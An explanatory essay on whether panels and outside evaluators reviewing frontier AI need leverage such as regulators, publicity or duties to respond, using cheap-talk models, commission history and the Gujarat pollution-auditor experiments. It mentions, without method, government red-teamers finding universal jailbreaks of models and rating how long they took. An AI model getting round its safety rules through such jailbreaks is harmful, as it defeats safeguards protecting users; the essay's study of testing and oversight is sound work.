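# Do advisory bodies that review frontier AI need outside leverage to get their recommendations implemented?

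## What advisory bodies can do, and what counts as leverage

An advisory body is a panel that examines a matter and recommends action but cannot order it. Legislatures and ministers have long appointed such panels to study hard problems, and companies now appoint them to study artificial intelligence. Much of the recent interest concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that train these systems, known as developers, let outsiders test some of them before release. The outsiders can report what they found and suggest a remedy, but the developer decides whether to act, unless a government has the power and the will to step in. People disagree about whether these reviewers need outside leverage before anyone acts on their advice.

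On 29 November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI systems, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the institute told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham took the warning to a parliamentary committee and announced a cabinet committee on AI. He also asked the developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The developers could decline the offer because the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026)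 had pointed out two weeks earlier in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

### From finding to implementation

A finding is something a reviewer reports to be true, whether or not they recommend anything. For example, a reviewer might find that a model will help plan a cyberattack after two hours of coaxing. A recommendation is an action a reviewer asks a named party to take, such as blocking that line of coaxing before release. Acceptance is a stated agreement to carry out a recommendation. Implementation means the recommended action has been carried out, which may not happen even after a developer accepts it.

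Many reviewers of frontier AI report findings without making recommendations. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, written under its earlier name, the institute said that its tests are not safety certificates and that they give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether and how to intervene. A body that makes no recommendations has no acceptance rate, so anyone who wants to measure its influence has to look for changes that followed its findings, which is harder.

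Public commissions are mostly advisory. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2017) lists 107 temporary commissions that the United States Congress created between 1989 and 2016. They usually cannot implement their own recommendations, and in most cases Congress has no obligation to act on their reports or even answer them. Some do have strong powers of inquiry. Congress often lets commissions that investigate a past event, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, compel witnesses to appear. A body that reviews AI systems may likewise be able to investigate without being able to implement its recommendations, or the reverse.

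An advisory body has legitimacy when the people affected accept that it is entitled to advise and has done so fairly. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute traces the legitimacy of outside evaluators to their independence and freedom from conflicts of interest. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that a commission with members from both parties may produce advice that both parties can accept. It also records complaints that commission members are unelected, may be unlike the population whose affairs they discuss, and may meet in private, and technical skill does not address these complaints.

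### Forms of leverage

External leverage is anything outside the advice itself that makes refusing it costly. A good argument does not count, however good it is. A newspaper that prints the argument might. Six forms come up repeatedly:

- A duty to respond, which obliges the recipient to answer each recommendation publicly and give reasons for any refusal. Congress bound itself more tightly than that in 1988, when it set up a commission on closing military bases. As the Congressional Research Service describes the scheme, Congress had to accept or reject the whole list of closures, so members could not pick it apart to save the bases in their own districts.
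- A regulator able to act on the advice. The European Union's AI Act created an AI Office with a mandate to evaluate general-purpose models, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) notes. A tester who sends findings to such an office has a reader other than the developer. Even where no regulator exists yet, developers may act because they believe that government will impose rules if voluntary action fails. Political scientists call that credible threat the shadow of hierarchy.
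- Control of money or purchases. A health ministry could, for instance, refuse to buy a system until its developer had repaired a fault that evaluators reported.
- Publicity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers from A+ to F, like American students. Anthropic came top.
- Organised pressure by affected groups. These are often excluded stakeholders, people affected by a decision who have no seat on the body that advises on it. Nurses who refused to work with a diagnostic model until its developer had carried out a safety panel's advice would be applying such pressure.
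- Public resignation. An adviser who leaves and says why deprives the company of a respectable name. A close recent case involves an employee: Polish Express, in *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over safety and went on to warn BBC viewers about AI-assisted hacking.

A panel with no powers of its own can benefit from the leverage of others, such as a regulator that reads its reports or a union that pushes for its recommendations.

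Leverage can also be used against the reviewer. Hagenstein (1977) recounts in *Commissions and Public Land Policies* that when Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress in 1909 for $50,000 to support his National Conservation Commission, Congress refused and passed an amendment meant to stop him from appointing more commissions like it. AI evaluators are vulnerable in a similar way. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which they describe a model and its testing. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, and developers funded some of the outside groups that helped evaluate their models.

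Reviewers also depend on developers for access. The British institute sees unreleased models under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The minister for AI announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot count on permanent access. A reviewer in that position risks losing access by pressing too hard. This is the main reason to think leverage could do harm, since a developer that fears the consequences of a review may show reviewers less.

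### Who reviews frontier AI

Five kinds of body do this work, and they differ most in what they may decide.

| Reviewer | Who sets it up | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Company-appointed panel | A developer, which picks outside experts | The content of its own advice |
| Company committee with decision rights | A developer's board or management | Whether a release goes ahead, within limits that the company sets |
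| Private evaluator | Its founders, with money from philanthropies, companies or governments | Its methods, and what it publishes where its agreements allow |
| Government institute | A state | What to test and what to tell ministers; nothing about release unless a law adds that power |
| International scientific panel | Several states or an international organisation | What its report says about the evidence |

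A third-party evaluator is any organisation outside the developer, whether a government institute or a private tester, that tests the developer's systems or examines its safety practices. Developers describe the role modestly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, for use "where appropriate" (*Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents them as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

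Outside testers can be free to choose their tests without having control over how the results are interpreted. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer's procedure, in which outside testers choose their own methods, from loose manual probing to automated runs. The developer's own experts then review the material and rate how severe the harms are. A tester could therefore find a serious flaw and the developer could rate it as minor. Some evaluators want an embedded assessment, a review in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. That would make a mistaken or convenient rating easier to spot, but it would not by itself give the outsiders a say in the rating.

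Government institutes have more official standing but, so far, little more influence over release decisions. The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), stated in its approach to evaluations that it was "not a regulator" and was not responsible for the release decisions of the companies it tested. International panels are even further removed from these decisions. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with an expert advisory panel from many countries and the United Nations, but the report has no authority over releases.

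Another kind of body may be coming. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The new body's leverage would depend largely on whether it could stop a release or only comment on one.

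### Three claims

People who disagree about leverage tend to be defending one of three claims:

1. Advice without leverage has no effect.
2. Leverage raises the rate of implementation.
3. Good evidence and trust are enough.

The boldest of these claims, and the easiest to refute, is that advice without leverage has no effect. One well-documented case of a developer changing course on advice it could have ignored would disprove it as stated. Some cases do fit the claim. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, recommended safety requirements for the outside businesses that build products on developers' models. Six months later it checked the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none had made the changes, according to *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*. But six months is a short time, and the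 response to a think tank's unsolicited advice is weak evidence of what an invited reviewer can achieve.

The claim that leverage raises the rate of implementation is more cautious, and it can be true even if developers follow a good deal of advice without being forced to. Testing it requires comparing similar recommendations with and without leverage behind them, and such pairs are scarce. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) counts developers' public responses to outside findings and finds few specific ones. It concludes that formal mechanisms for response and follow-up could make responses more consistent. The "could" is warranted, because a shortage of responses without such mechanisms does not show what would happen with them. Not every form of leverage is effective, either, since companies can evidently weaken their safety commitments despite publicity.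 In the month that the Future of Life Institute published its summer grades, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

Those who think good evidence and trust are enough see the evaluator as a colleague. The AI Security Institute calls itself a "constructive partner" to developers and gives the example of a company that strengthens its safeguards after learning exactly which attacks got through. This view has some support. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement by the UK government's account. The institute had been working with companies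 on their safeguards and had no power to force changes. But the government is describing its own institute, and developers have their own reasons to fix such weaknesses.

*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if the underlying tests are rigorous and feed effectively into decisions. A rigorous test can still fail to influence a decision if its results go to someone with no authority over the release date.

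The claims cannot all be true. If evidence and trust are always enough, leverage adds nothing, and if unforced advice never works, evidence and trust are never enough. But each claim could be true of a different kind of request. A developer may gladly patch a jailbreak that an outsider reports but refuse to postpone a launch unless pressured. A list of followed recommendations is therefore of little use unless it also shows what the developer had to give up to follow each one.

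### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

The obvious way to settle the matter is to count how many recommendations the recipients accept. Unfortunately the count is easy to misread.

In a hypothetical case, a safety panel gives a developer ten recommendations and the developer accepts eight, an acceptance rate of 80%. The developer had already planned six of those eight before the panel met. If it would have carried out those six anyway, the panel changed at most two decisions, or 20% of what it asked for. The panel may have changed fewer, because the developer may have had other reasons for accepting the other two, such as a rival's example, and may never carry them out. But companies drop plans when money or time runs short, and advice sometimes prevents that, so the panel may also have affected some of the six. Measuring the panel's effect would require the company's internal plans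 from before the review, which outsiders rarely see.

Suppose another panel makes ten recommendations, none of which the developer had already planned, and the developer accepts and carries out four. This panel's acceptance rate is 40%, half the first panel's, but it may have led to twice as many changes.

Real panels often resemble the one with the flattering score. Hagenstein, a former senior staff member of an American commission on public land, repeats a journalist's list of reasons why presidents appoint commissions, which begins with obtaining "the blessing of distinguished men for something you want to do anyway". He adds that it is hard to attribute results to a commission, because it disbands after reporting and other people are ready to claim the credit if something happens. Burnham's cabinet committee on AI is similarly hard to attribute. He announced it one day after the date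 on the institute's letter, but governments seldom design a committee overnight, so the letter may have prompted it or merely supported a decision he had already made.

Published rates may count successful commissions rather than implemented recommendations. Hagenstein cites a study by Thomas Wolanin of presidential commissions from Truman to Nixon, which found that 58% of commission reports led to the implementation of significant or major recommendations. A commission could count as a success if a few of its important proposals were implemented and dozens of others were not, so the 58% figure doesn't show how likely any single recommendation is to be implemented.

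Vague wording also inflates the numbers, because an official can accept a vague recommendation without committing to much. Most commissions want a unanimous report, and Hagenstein thinks that they often make their recommendations vague to get one. The Public Land Commission of 1879 proposed sorting federal land into classes such as arable, pasture and timber, but made little effort to explain how to tell them apart.

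Finally, advisory bodies may ask only for what they expect to get. If a panel drops a request because it expects a refusal, that request never appears in the statistics. If the panel in the invented case had wanted to delay the launch but decided not to say so, the 80% figure would leave out its most important request. Advisers who gain leverage may also start asking for harder things, so their acceptance rate could fall even as their influence grows.

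## Theory: why a decision-maker would follow advice it is free to refuse

A developer that could ignore an adviser may still listen, because the adviser often knows something useful. But the adviser may also want more caution than the developer does, and may exaggerate to get it. A developer that suspects this will discount the advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information an adviser can still convey under these conditions.

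### Advice between parties who disagree

In models of what economists call cheap talk, an adviser observes a fact that the recipient cannot see and sends a message about it. The recipient then chooses an action that affects them both. The adviser gives up nothing by sending the message, nobody can check it, and the recipient makes no promise about how it will respond. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of such models, gives the example of spending on a public project. Both sides want the spending to match the need, but the adviser always wants to spend a bit more than the recipient does.

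Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard case in an MIT lecture, *Lecture 4*. In an AI version of it, the hidden fact is how dangerous a new system is, θ, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The developer picks a level of precaution, a, on the same scale. Its loss is (a − θ)², so it wants precaution to equal danger, and big mistakes hurt it far more than small ones. The adviser's loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is the adviser's bias. If b is 0.1 and the danger is 0.5, the developer wants precaution of 0.5 and the adviser wants 0.6.

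Exact reports can't be credible here. If the developer believed every number, an adviser that saw a danger of 0.3 would report 0.4 and get exactly what it wanted. A developer that understood this would stop taking the numbers literally.

Coarser messages can be credible, though. Let the adviser say only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at x. After "low" the developer knows that the danger lies between 0 and x, so it chooses the middle of that range, x/2. After "high" it chooses (1 + x)/2. The adviser has no reason to lie if, when the danger is exactly x, it likes the two actions equally. That happens when its ideal, x + b, lies halfway between them:

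x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the line falls at 0.3. The developer chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An adviser that sees a danger of 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers to say "low" if it sees less danger than 0.3, and "high" if it sees more. The developer can therefore believe both messages, although nothing punishes a lie.

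As the bias grows, the line moves towards 0, which it reaches at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or above, the adviser can convey nothing. When interests are closer, the adviser can be more precise. A bias below 1/12 allows three different messages, and at a bias of 0.05 the lines dividing them fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such arrangements exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

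In theory, then, advice can matter without leverage, even between parties who disagree. A developer with no information would always choose 0.5, and its expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If an adviser with a bias of 0.1 honestly sends one of two possible messages, that loss falls to about 0.031, a reduction of 63%, and the adviser gains as well.

However, the advice does not raise the average level of precaution, which the adviser wanted to be 0.6. With advice, the developer chooses 0.15 in three cases out of ten and 0.65 in the other seven, which averages 0.5, the same level it would have chosen without advice. The advice only moves precaution to where the danger is. To get more caution than a well-informed developer would choose for itself, the adviser needs something besides information.

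"Low" is also more precise than "high", because it narrows the danger to a range of 0.3 rather than 0.7. A panel with a reputation for caution is therefore most informative when it reports that a system is fairly safe, and its warnings are vaguer than it would like.

Even this much communication isn't guaranteed. *Signaling Games* points out that cheap talk always permits an outcome in which the recipient ignores every message and the adviser, expecting that, says nothing meaningful. This can happen even when their interests are identical. An adviser who wants maximum precaution whatever the danger also can't convey anything about a single yes-or-no question, because it would always give the same answer.

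Such an adviser may still be able to rank problems. Wolitzky gives an example from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale. By saying which good is better, the seller raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains too. An evaluator who wants a developer to fix every flaw might likewise be credible about which flaw is worst. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile, because a seller who slightly prefers one option could start to let that preference determine what they say.

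The recipient in the 1982 model also cannot commit itself in advance, and more outcomes become possible if it can. If the developer let the adviser with a bias of 0.1 decide, precaution would always be 0.1 higher than the developer prefers. That is a loss of 0.01, about a third of what the developer loses by keeping the decision. It could therefore do better by giving up its right to refuse, but it would want that right back as soon as the adviser chose an expensive delay. A law or contract that held the developer to its promise would be external leverage, and in this case the developer would have reason to want it.

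All of this assumes that nobody can check the adviser's claims, but AI evaluators can often prove theirs. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates models of unverifiable claims from models in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie. *Signaling Games* gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least to a certain standard but not that she plays no better, because the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. Similarly, AI evaluators can show a developer a working jailbreak without the developer having to trust them, but showing that no jailbreak exists is much harder. Even when evaluators prove that a flaw is real, the developer still has to decide whether fixing it is worth the money.

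### A rule for implementation

That decision can be reduced to a simple rule. Let B be the developer's own benefit from carrying out a recommendation and C the cost. Let L be the loss it would suffer if someone punished it for refusing, and p the chance of that loss. A developer that weighs only these things acts if

B + pL ≥ C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that following a recommendation costs a developer 60 (C) and benefits it by 15 (B). The developer would refuse on those terms. If refusing also carried a 50% chance of losing 40 to bad publicity, the expected loss of 20 would raise the total in favor of following the advice to 35, which is still less than 60. Even certain bad publicity would raise it only to 55. If the developer instead faced a 30% chance that a regulator would impose a loss of 200, the expected loss of 60 would raise the total to 75, and the developer would follow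 the recommendation.

The same benefit and the same two kinds of leverage give different results for recommendations that cost more or less.

| Invented recommendation | Cost | No leverage (total 15) | Publicity (total 35) | Regulator (total 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a reported jailbreak | 10 | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Repeat a round of tests | 30 | Refuses | Acts | Acts |
| Withhold a feature | 60 | Refuses | Refuses | Acts |
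| Postpone the launch | 100 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Outside leverage matters only for recommendations that a developer would refuse without pressure but accept with it. It makes no difference to a patch the developer already wants, or to a postponement so damaging to the developer that it would refuse even with a regulator watching.

An adviser can also change B and C. Information about a danger the developer had underestimated raises B, but by less if the developer suspects exaggeration, as in the cheap-talk model. Practical help with the repair lowers C. When the advice is to postpone, much of C may be the ground lost to rivals. A rule that bound every developer would then lower C for each of them, as well as threatening a penalty.

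The rule crudely treats a company as a single calculating decision-maker, leaving out staff who think a safeguard is simply right. Nobody outside the company can observe the rule's four quantities accurately. The rule is still useful for showing how a given kind of leverage is supposed to work, whether by raising p, raising L or making the threat easier to believe.

### Threats, alarms and departures

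Government can exert leverage before it passes any law. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental policy at the European level, where officials often rely on industry's expertise. They asked whether voluntary agreements need the threat of government action behind them, and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. In the rule, L is the burden of an unwelcome law and p is the chance that refusal will bring it about.

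Strictly, p should count only the added risk of a law that comes from refusing. Volunteering doesn't help companies avoid a law if one is coming whatever they do, and they have nothing to avoid if none is coming. The threat therefore works best when companies believe that their own conduct will decide whether a law passes, which is a narrower condition than believing that government is serious.

A credible threat of legislation can fail. Niclas Meyer examined self-regulation in Europe's intermodal transport industry, which moves goods by more than one means of transport. The industry regarded the European Commission's threat to legislate as very credible, and public authorities had a comparatively high degree of control over the private process. Yet the threat did not have the predicted effect, which Meyer calls puzzling. This case counts against treating credibility as sufficient, though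 one case doesn't overturn Héritier and Eckert's finding.

A regulator also has to learn that someone has refused good advice. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the United States Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do, looking for violations. With "fire alarms", it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer alarms, because patrols spend time on conduct nobody minds and can miss the violations voters care about, whereas with alarms the complainants do much of the searching at their own expense.

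Evaluators who publish their recommendations can serve as a fire alarm for AI, raising p without requiring a regulator to inspect every system. But an alarm is useless if nobody has the power to respond, and it favours people who know they have been harmed and have the means to complain. Excluded stakeholders may lack both the knowledge and the means. For example, a worker rejected for a job by an automated system may never find out that an evaluator had warned about that system.

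People can also put pressure on an organisation by leaving it. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how customers and members respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could plausibly leave. But easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to go. Loyalty makes them stay longer.

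Advisers face this choice as well, as resignations from company panels show. An adviser who resigns can no longer threaten to leave and loses whatever influence the seat gave, but one who will never resign is easy to discount. Hirschman saw this among American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government, where their colleagues came to treat them as house dissenters with predictable objections. An adviser who gives up a fee and a prestigious title over a safety problem is also harder to dismiss as exaggerating than one who writes a stern memo. Economists call the deliberate destruction of one's own payoff "burning money", and *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* analyses how it can convey information in Crawford and Sobel's setting.

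### How advice works without force

The discussion so far has been about whether a recipient carried out a particular recommendation, which is instrumental use of advice. Some scholars of advice would object that this is the wrong place to look for influence. Carol Weiss argued in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) that social research more often affects policy by changing how officials understand a problem. Ideas reach officials gradually and by many routes, and officials often can't name the study that changed their minds. Weiss called this enlightenment, and later writers usually call it conceptual use.

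Conceptual use needs no leverage, and a count of accepted recommendations would miss it. A developer might reject a panel's proposed test one year and design a similar one two years later because its staff had come to see the risk differently. In the terms of the rule, B rose slowly. This is a serious point in favour of persuasion, but Weiss warned that mistaken and oversimplified ideas can spread in the same way as sound ones. The process is also slow, so it offers little help to an evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw two weeks before a release. And because almost any later change could count as delayed influence, claims of conceptual use are hard to refute. They need evidence of how the advice led to the change, such as internal documents or testimony from the people who changed their minds.

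*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) argues that scientific information is more likely to influence action when the people concerned see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if it rests on adequate evidence and argument, salient if it bears on the decision at hand, and legitimate if the people who produced it were unbiased and treated differing values and interests fairly. Efforts to improve one of these qualities often damage another. For instance, adding representatives of affected groups to a panel may make its report more legitimate but less credible to specialists.

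The 1982 model suggests a similar tension over who should sit on a panel. A developer learns most from advisers whose interests are close to its own, because they have little reason to exaggerate to it, but outsiders have the most reason to distrust those advisers. If a developer picks friendly experts, outsiders can't tell from that choice alone whether it wants accurate advice or a favorable review.

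### Advice for show, and control of the advisers

Sometimes the recipient has little interest in what the advice contains. In a study of European Union immigration policy, *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008), Christina Boswell distinguished two symbolic uses of expertise. An organisation may consult experts to look competent, whatever they recommend, or use their work to support a position it already holds. Gornitzka and Holst, in *The Role of Expert Knowledge in EU Executive Institutions* (2015), describe the setting in which this makes sense. Citizens seem to accept decisions that rest on expert advice, while the authority of experts is increasingly contested and opposing sides use specialised knowledge against each other.

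Symbolic use does not fit the B + pL rule, because the recipient benefits from having a panel whether or not it implements anything. A recipient that wants support for its position also has good reason to make sure the panel's recommendations agree with that position.

Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, investigated how governments control advisory commissions. They interviewed 15 civil servants and 11 academics in Norway and compiled data on 413 temporary commissions with more than 4,000 members. Politicians almost never interfered once a commission was at work, and none of the civil servants could recall a minister trying to. Overt meddling would have destroyed the appearance of independence that made the commission valuable. Politicians instead exercised control beforehand, by setting the terms of reference and choosing the members.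 One civil servant described a commission instructed to assess whether a programme should continue, which made it fairly plain that the members were supposed to propose cuts.

Civil servants had more ways to influence a commission. They drafted the terms of reference, proposed the first list of names and usually staffed the secretariat, which did much of the writing. Ministry officials made up 63% of commission secretaries. One academic recalled that the secretariat had rewritten large parts of a chapter between meetings, deleting points the members had agreed on. Another, who chaired a commission for the finance ministry, told the secretaries to follow his instructions and said they "got furious".

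Hesstvedt and Christensen looked for political selection by counting academics who had served on several commissions, but only under governments of the left or only under the centre-right. The average commission had 2.55 academics, of whom 0.57, a little over a fifth, fit this description. That suggests political selection, but the measure must also include some academics who weren't chosen for their politics. If the two sides appointed equally often and chose at random, half of all academics with exactly two appointments would have received both from the same side. The interviews are better evidence of intent, but they come from only 26 people in one country.

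For AI, this means that leverage to get a recommendation implemented may come too late. If a developer's terms of reference exclude the launch date, the panel will never recommend postponing the launch, so a duty to respond to recommendations will not make the developer address postponement. A panel that sets its own questions and hires its own staff can examine subjects the developer would have excluded, which a threat of penalties for ignoring its recommendations would not enable it to do.

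### Does leverage spoil the advice?

The main theoretical case against leverage is that it corrupts the information good advice depends on. It leads developers to show reviewers less, and it may lead reviewers to soften findings that would have large consequences. A tester who would write "serious" in a private memo may hesitate if the word would halt a launch and invite a lawsuit.

Crawford and Sobel's model supports the worry that a developer will hide information from a reviewer that can punish it. The developer is now the adviser, since it knows its system best, and the reviewer is the recipient. Suppose the developer wants the reviewer to treat the system as slightly safer than it is, with a bias of 0.05. It can then credibly send three different messages. If the threat of a penalty raises the bias to 0.25, the reviewer can learn nothing from the developer's unsupported word.

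Whether leverage is worthwhile depends on how much information the reviewer loses and how many more fixes the developer makes. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has ten flaws. A reviewer without leverage hears about all ten, and the developer fixes four. A reviewer with leverage learns of only seven, but the developer fixes six, which is a better result. If the developer instead concealed seven flaws and fixed the remaining three, leverage would have made things worse. Evidence that companies become more guarded is therefore not enough to settle the argument, because the objection holds only if the loss of information outweighs the gain in implementation.

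The loss also depends on what the penalty punishes. A fine for every flaw that a reviewer finds gives the developer a reason to hide flaws, while a fine for concealment gives it a reason to reveal them. If revealing a flaw would cost the developer 60, and hiding it carries a 30% chance of a penalty of 250, the expected cost of hiding is 75, so the developer does better to reveal it. A duty to respond has a similar advantage because it penalizes silence rather than the finding itself. Penalties for concealment require some chance of discovery, which is a good argument for embedded assessment, because reviewers who can read the documents and question the staff depend less on what managers choose to tell them.

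Companies may also have reasons to disclose test results without a penalty for staying silent. *Signaling Games* sets out the argument for evidence that people can withhold but cannot fake. The developer with the best results publishes them. The developer with the next best results then publishes too, so that outsiders don't assume its results are as bad as those of the developers below it. This continues until outsiders treat silence as a sign of bad results. The argument requires everyone to agree on what counts as a better result, and more general theoretical models do not always predict full disclosure. It also requires outsiders to know that the results exist. A developer that never ran the test has no results to publish or hide, so a rule against concealment may need to be combined with a rule that requires testing.

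Reviewers without leverage also face pressure to soften their findings. An evaluator who can see a system only with the developer's permission has a reason to be gentle, much as auditors do when the companies they audit pay them. A legal right of access would remove that reason, even if it gave the evaluator no say over the release. It may also help to have one body report findings and another decide on penalties, though the people writing the report would still know it was going to the body that decides on penalties.

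A second reviewer may be a better safeguard. Wolitzky describes a model in which two advisers both know the truth, and the recipient responds to any disagreement with an action that both of them dislike, so neither gains by lying if the other is honest. He concedes that such an action may not exist. Two evaluators of an AI system would also see slightly different things, so an honest disagreement could look as if one of them had softened their findings. Still, an evaluator who knows that someone else is testing the same system takes a greater risk by reporting a serious problem as minor.

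## Experiments on evidence, auditing and publicity

Economists ran a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether a second check keeps reviewers honest. Since 1996 the state has required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. The auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions, recommends improvements and reports to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement at a random half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

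### Auditors the factory doesn't pay

The old system had strict rules. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost around 40,000. So some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

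The reform had four parts. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

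At plants outside the reform, where the old system still applied, auditors reported 7% of airborne particulate readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings were just inside the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

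The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the reform worked by changing auditors' behaviour rather than by attracting more honest auditors. Some cheating continued. Under the reform, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

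About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the cuts came from the plants furthest over it. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of the estimated difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings are genuine, such as the plants' records of past violations.

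Honest reports put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of punishment. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. In the implementation rule, B + pL ≥ C, honest audits raised p, the chance that a polluter would be penalized. The regulator already imposed the penalty, L, and had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Without such a regulator, honest audits in Gujarat might have produced accurate reports without reducing pollution.

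The reform came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the reform when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. In each year, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit report under either system, and making auditors more independent can't help where no audit takes place.

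### More inspections, same penalties

The same four economists also tested the regulator's own inspections in Gujarat and reported the results in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The experiment doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants chosen at random rather than by the regulator. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

The authors attribute the weak result to poor targeting. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on random visits than on visits the regulator chose. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio depends on the model, but the small effect of the extra visits is an experimental result.

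The regulator seldom took severe action over modest violations, and the extra visits did not change that, so a plant slightly over the limit could still expect no serious consequence. This is evidence against the hope that more testing will by itself produce safer conduct. It is also evidence against giving reviewers no discretion, since the officials apparently knew which plants to inspect.

### Officials who are free to ignore the evidence

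Unlike Gujarat's plants, which had a regulator to worry about, American cities can ignore the results of their own policy trials without penalty. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. Most of the trials tested small changes to letters or emails, such as a plainer reminder to pay a fine. Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every city department involved whether it had used the tested version after the trial.

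The cities adopted a tested change after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%), even though the changes were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and legal and communications officials had usually cleared them beforehand.

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to adoption. The table gives the share of trials that led to adoption, by result and circumstances.

| What differed between trials | Adoption in the less favourable case | Adoption in the more favourable case |
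|---|---|---|
| Result: zero or negative, or positive and statistically significant | 25% | 30% |
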